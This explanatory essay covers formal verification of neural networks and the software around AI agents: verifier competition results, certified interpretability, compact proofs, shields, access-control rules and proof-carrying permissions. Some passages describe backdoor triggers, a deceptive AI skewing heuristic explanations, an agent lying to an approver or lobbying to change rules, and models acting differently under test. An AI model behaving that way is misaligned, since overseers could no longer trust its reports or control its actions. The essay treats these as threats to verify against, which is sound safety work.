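A tiny network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y is enough to illustrate the method:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

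The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the network answers "yes" when y > 0, and we want to prove that it does so for every x from −1 to 1. A verifier could try three methods:

- Intervals: h₁ is between 0 and 1, and so is h₂. Therefore y ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which isn't enough.
- Straight lines: h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 on this range, and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines always add up to 1, so y ≥ 0.5 and the property holds.
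- Separate cases: if x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ = x ≤ 1, so y ≥ 0.5. The case x < 0 works the same way.

The interval method fails because it doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1. All three methods are sound, because each allows every output that the network can produce and perhaps some that it can't. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if this larger set of outputs has the property, the network has it too. The network might still have the property even if the larger set doesn't.

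Larger networks alternate between linear steps and functions such as ReLU. With the shapes that verifiers commonly use, the linear steps lose no precision, but ReLU loses some whenever a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, and the error spreads to later layers.

### Why exact answers can take so long

Splitting into cases always gives an exact answer for a ReLU network eventually, but every neuron whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases. Fifty such neurons give about 10¹⁵ cases. The best verifiers therefore start by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines, and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

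No verification method is likely to be fast on every network, because networks can encode hard logic puzzles. For example, the rule "A or B or not C" can be checked by a neuron that computes max(0, c − a − b), where a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron gives 1 when the rule is broken and 0 otherwise. A network can contain one such neuron for each rule in a puzzle and output 1 minus their sum. If extra neurons ensure that only the inputs 0 and 1 count, the output can reach 1 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every rule. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

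Like the undecidability argument, this result is about the worst case. The field's annual competition included 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the 13 tools solved every puzzle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the numbers that training sets.

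| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

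Dalrymple notes that formal methods now apply to networks with more than 100 million parameters. VGG16 is one such network, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the 18 VGG16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's neurons in a predictable state.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of their 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, multiply values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of unaltered images correctly. But the benchmark's creators had removed the easiest properties, so deciding 123 out of 200 understates what the tool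 can do.

A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties. The benchmark can't confirm this, because its creators had removed any property they could find a counterexample to. A tool that answered "proved" every time would have got the same score. ACT also received penalties for ten answers elsewhere in the competition.

Wrong answers are a general problem, because these verifiers are large programs without a small kernel to check their work. The organisers penalised 1,135 answers, although 955 came from one unfinished tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so the system model can differ slightly from the network that people run.

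AI has made verifiers much easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It incurred no penalties and came second in a verifier competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. However, it combines much the same techniques as other verifiers, and it left 89 of the 200 transformer properties undecided.

A better prover also can't help when a property is false, as 662 of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers were. Someone has to train a more robust network instead, and more robust networks tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. A similar network trained for ε = 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and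 was provably robust on 35.5%.

### From image classifiers to language models

The sentence classifiers come closer to language than anything else in the competition, but their input is a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence. The proof covers only the small network that classifies the list, and nobody has verified the language model.

Researchers often study a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose neurons they can label with concepts. A safety auditor who relies on these labels needs the stand-in to match the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute guaranteed limits on the mismatch within single layers of GPT-2 and other models when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90%.

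Even with the retrained stand-in, the proofs guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active concepts remain among the most active after rewording. GPT-2 itself isn't robust to rewording. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so the stand-in may not be the main cause of the weak guarantees.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They propose joining proofs about single layers into one proof about the whole model. This works only if the proof about each layer covers every output that the previous layer might produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the range they could handle was about five times too small.

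*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to check all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. In 40% of 50 samples, it certified that small changes to the numbers representing a prompt would not change the predicted next word. The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it had certified 54% of samples, but tests showed that some of those certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, tests found no errors. Because testing determined the factor, these certificates are closer to well-tested estimates than to proofs.

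Today's large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2, and they write long answers in which every word depends on the earlier ones. A robustness proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one prompt, while people want safety for all prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten fragments, so proving robustness around a million prompts would leave almost all of them uncovered.

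### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

If people understood how a model works, they might be able to prove something about all its inputs without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 very small transformers. Each had learned to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. For each model, the researchers wanted to prove that

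(the share of all possible inputs that the model gets right) ≥ b,

with b as high as possible.

There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model.

The researchers then worked out that each model gives every number in the list a weight, and that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 40, 7, 45, the number 45 gets nearly 500 times the weight of 40. The model then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

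This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. One checks only lists with at most three different numbers, because a model that gets all the relevant simplified lists right must also get the original list right. Shorter proofs group many small numbers together and assume the worst case for all of them. The table gives average results for some of the 102 strategies the team tried.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
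|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify one part of the model, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The explanation first reduces the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction, about 16-fold, lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

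Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to judge explanations of AI models. In one follow-up, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a finite group. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but were only about three times faster than trying every input.

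The main obstacle was noise, the small irregular errors that remained after the researchers had explained the main part of a calculation. These errors largely cancel out in practice, but a proof must allow for all of them pushing in the same harmful direction unless someone can rule that out. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately, their upper bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

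### What AI provers would change

A compact proof consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation gives a valid lower limit on the accuracy of any model of a given design, and a computer then runs the calculation on one model's parameters. AI could write and formalize such arguments quickly, and try thousands of strategies, compared with the 102 that people tried. That would save labour but wouldn't strengthen a weak guarantee. Ladner and Althoff used AI to write their code and formalize their proofs in Lean, but their limits were still too loose to cover the whole model.

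More computing power wouldn't help much either. Every extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so a million times as much computing power would extend the exhaustive proof from lists of four numbers to lists of about seven.

Getting a strong guarantee from a short proof requires finding more structure in the model. AI could help with this too, by proposing explanations and keeping those that give the best guarantees. This would ease the trade-off between proof length and strength of guarantee, but only where there is structure to find. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why small errors don't accumulate across a network's layers. If they are right, even a better prover will often fail to find a short proof, because none exists. Nobody has established whether this is true of large language models.

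If people understand a model completely, they may no longer need it. A one-line program that returns the largest of four numbers is always right and easy to verify, and it could replace all 151 transformers. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to replace much more capable models in the same way, by extracting what the models have learned as ordinary code. Nobody knows how to write ordinary code that can do what a large language model does.

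### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has proposed accepting arguments weaker than proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are connected. Unlike a proof, the resulting estimate can change when someone finds a new argument.

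Suppose a model's calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each between −1 and 1. A proof that knows nothing else has to allow for a total error of 10,000. If the errors are independent and average zero, the chance that the total is 500 or more in either direction is at most

2 × exp(−500² / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0000075,

or less than one in 100,000. The heuristic estimate is far more useful than the worst case, and for ordinary inputs it is probably closer to the truth.

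The assumption is most likely to fail where safety matters most. For example, someone might have trained the model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase, and that phrase could push thousands of errors in the same direction. The center hopes to use explanations to detect such cases. Given an explanation of a model's good behaviour during training, a monitor could raise an alarm when the model produces similar-looking behaviour for a different reason.

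Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation is only as trustworthy as its author. A deceptive AI system could mislead people by leaving an important connection out of an estimate, because the result may look just like one made in good faith. Heuristic explanations could be valuable for monitoring a model, but they can't replace the proofs that a gatekeeper would demand from an untrusted AI system.

### Shields

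Dalrymple writes that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible", and proposes instead using such AI to develop specifications and solutions that people can certify. Engineers can also leave the AI model unverified and prove properties of a smaller program that controls what the model does.

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a program called a shield, which checks each action the system chooses. The shield allows an action only if the system can still stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action.

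Take the water tank again, which is 100 centimetres deep, can release up to a tenth of its water each minute, and then receives up to 8 centimetres of rain. Suppose an AI model chooses how much to release. If the depth is x, the shield allows a release of u centimetres only if

x − u + 8 ≤ 100.

At 90 centimetres the model is allowed to release nothing, but at 95 it must release at least 3 centimetres. Even when the tank is full, the model can release 10 centimetres, which leaves at most 98 after the rain, so the shield always has a safe option and the tank never overflows. The proof uses no facts about the AI model, so it works equally well for a model with a million times as many parameters.

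The shield's rule covers only depth readings and valve commands, so it can't account for people walking in the channel below the tank. At 95 centimetres, the shield would require the release of water even if it would hit them. Engineers could add a sensor and another rule, but then they would have to decide what the shield should do when the tank is nearly full and people are in the channel.

More complicated systems need a description of all the states from which they can stay safe. AI provers could help greatly by finding an invariant that describes these states and proving that it holds.

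Researchers also train small neural networks to recognise safe states and then verify those networks. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 of them, for machines described by two to six numbers. The winning tool proved that six were right everywhere in the range it checked and that the other six were not. In another benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, the proofs used a neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so they apply to a real drone only if the imitation is good enough.

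### Rules about access

Most AI agents act through software, where the equivalent of a shield is a program that grants or refuses access. Cedar, a language from Amazon, lets developers write rules about who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. For example, the rules might permit an agent to read files in the invoices folder but forbid it to send email outside the company.

*Cedar* (Cutler et al., 2024) describes a language for writing rules that permit or forbid requests. The language's developers modelled the program that applies the rules and proved basic facts about the model, such as that it refuses every request no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. They then ran the model and the working program on large numbers of random inputs to check that the two agree. AI provers could replace this testing with a proof that they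 always agree.

Cedar's rules are also simple enough for automatic tools to analyse. A company can use these tools to check whether any request would let an agent change the payroll, or whether a new set of rules permits anything the old set refused. The answer covers every possible request, whichever AI model makes it.

These proofs cover only requests that go through Cedar. Cedar describes each request mainly by its user, action, resource and some context, such as the time, so a rule can determine whether an agent may send an email to a colleague, but not whether the email is honest.

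Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. Suppose an agent may read customer records and post on the company's public website. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent publish the records. Engineers can add a rule that no agent may post after it has read a record. The rule is exact, and compliance with it can be proved, but it also stops the agent from reading a customer's complaint and then posting a notice about the fault that caused it. Enforcing a less strict rule would require judging whether the notice reveals anything private, which depends on the meaning of the text.

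### Actions that carry a proof

Under Cedar, the system that receives a request works out whether to allow it. In *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (1999), Appel and Felten proposed that the requester should instead supply a proof of permission, much as proof-carrying code arrives with a proof of safety. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models, for example in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026).

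Suppose an agent wants to pay invoice 17, for $400. It might present three digitally signed statements:

1. The finance director says that any manager may approve invoices of up to $1,000.
2. The personnel department says that Ravi is a manager.
3. Ravi says that the company should pay invoice 17.

Because 400 ≤ 1,000, the permission follows from these statements, and the agent supplies the derivation. The payment system checks the signatures and each step. It doesn't need built-in rules for how every department delegates authority, and it doesn't have to search for the derivation. In a large organisation the derivation could be long, and AI provers would be good at finding it.

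Agents could also prove facts about the effects of their actions. Before changing a database, for instance, an agent could prove that its commands delete no record less than five years old. This proof needs a system model of the database, which current methods can readily produce.

Neither kind of proof would show that invoice 17 is fake. A signature shows that someone used Ravi's key, but the agent may have lied to Ravi when it asked for approval. An agent might also try to get the rules changed. Tegmark and Omohundro would limit this with rules about changing the rules, such as a precise voting procedure. That would stop an agent from rewriting the rules itself, but not from persuading the voters.

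Chat assistants are the hardest case, because their actions are the words they send. A program that blocked harmful answers would have to recognise them, which in practice requires another AI model. The researchers who built the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP suggest using verified networks as such filters. But their proofs only establish that a filter classifies sentences close to a known example the same way as that example, not that it recognises every harmful sentence.

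### A test for proofs about AI models

If a program can check a rule on each input and output, engineers can enforce the rule with a gatekeeper and don't need a proof about the AI model. Proofs about the model would be most useful for properties that no single answer can reveal, such as whether the model behaves the same way when it has reason to think that people are testing it.

Researchers could turn this into an exact statement. For example, a model that can call a payment tool might receive a prompt with 20 details that could suggest it is a test, such as dates, file names and user names. If each detail has ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ versions of the prompt, far too many for a gatekeeper to compare. Researchers would need to prove that the model calls the tool on all of them or on none. The specification format introduced for VNN-COMP 2026 is a step towards such claims, because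 it can describe properties that involve more than one network.

The researchers would also train a second copy of the model to call the tool only for one secret combination of details. A sound verifier must never certify this copy, and a good one would find the combination. Verifiers can already do something similar on a small scale. In a VNN-COMP benchmark with counterexamples hidden in networks of about 1.7 million parameters, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 properties.

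A convincing proof would have to cover thousands of different prompts and a model capable enough to use as an agent. Researchers could start with a model of GPT-2's size and let AI agents choose the proof strategy and retrain the model to make it easier to verify. They could then repeat this with models ten and a hundred times larger. If the verifier still succeeded and the computation it needed grew roughly in proportion to the model's size, proofs could cover at least some of an AI model's behaviour. If the verifier failed after a few more layers, no matter how the agents explained or retrained the model, developers would have good reason to concentrate on proofs about the software around the model.
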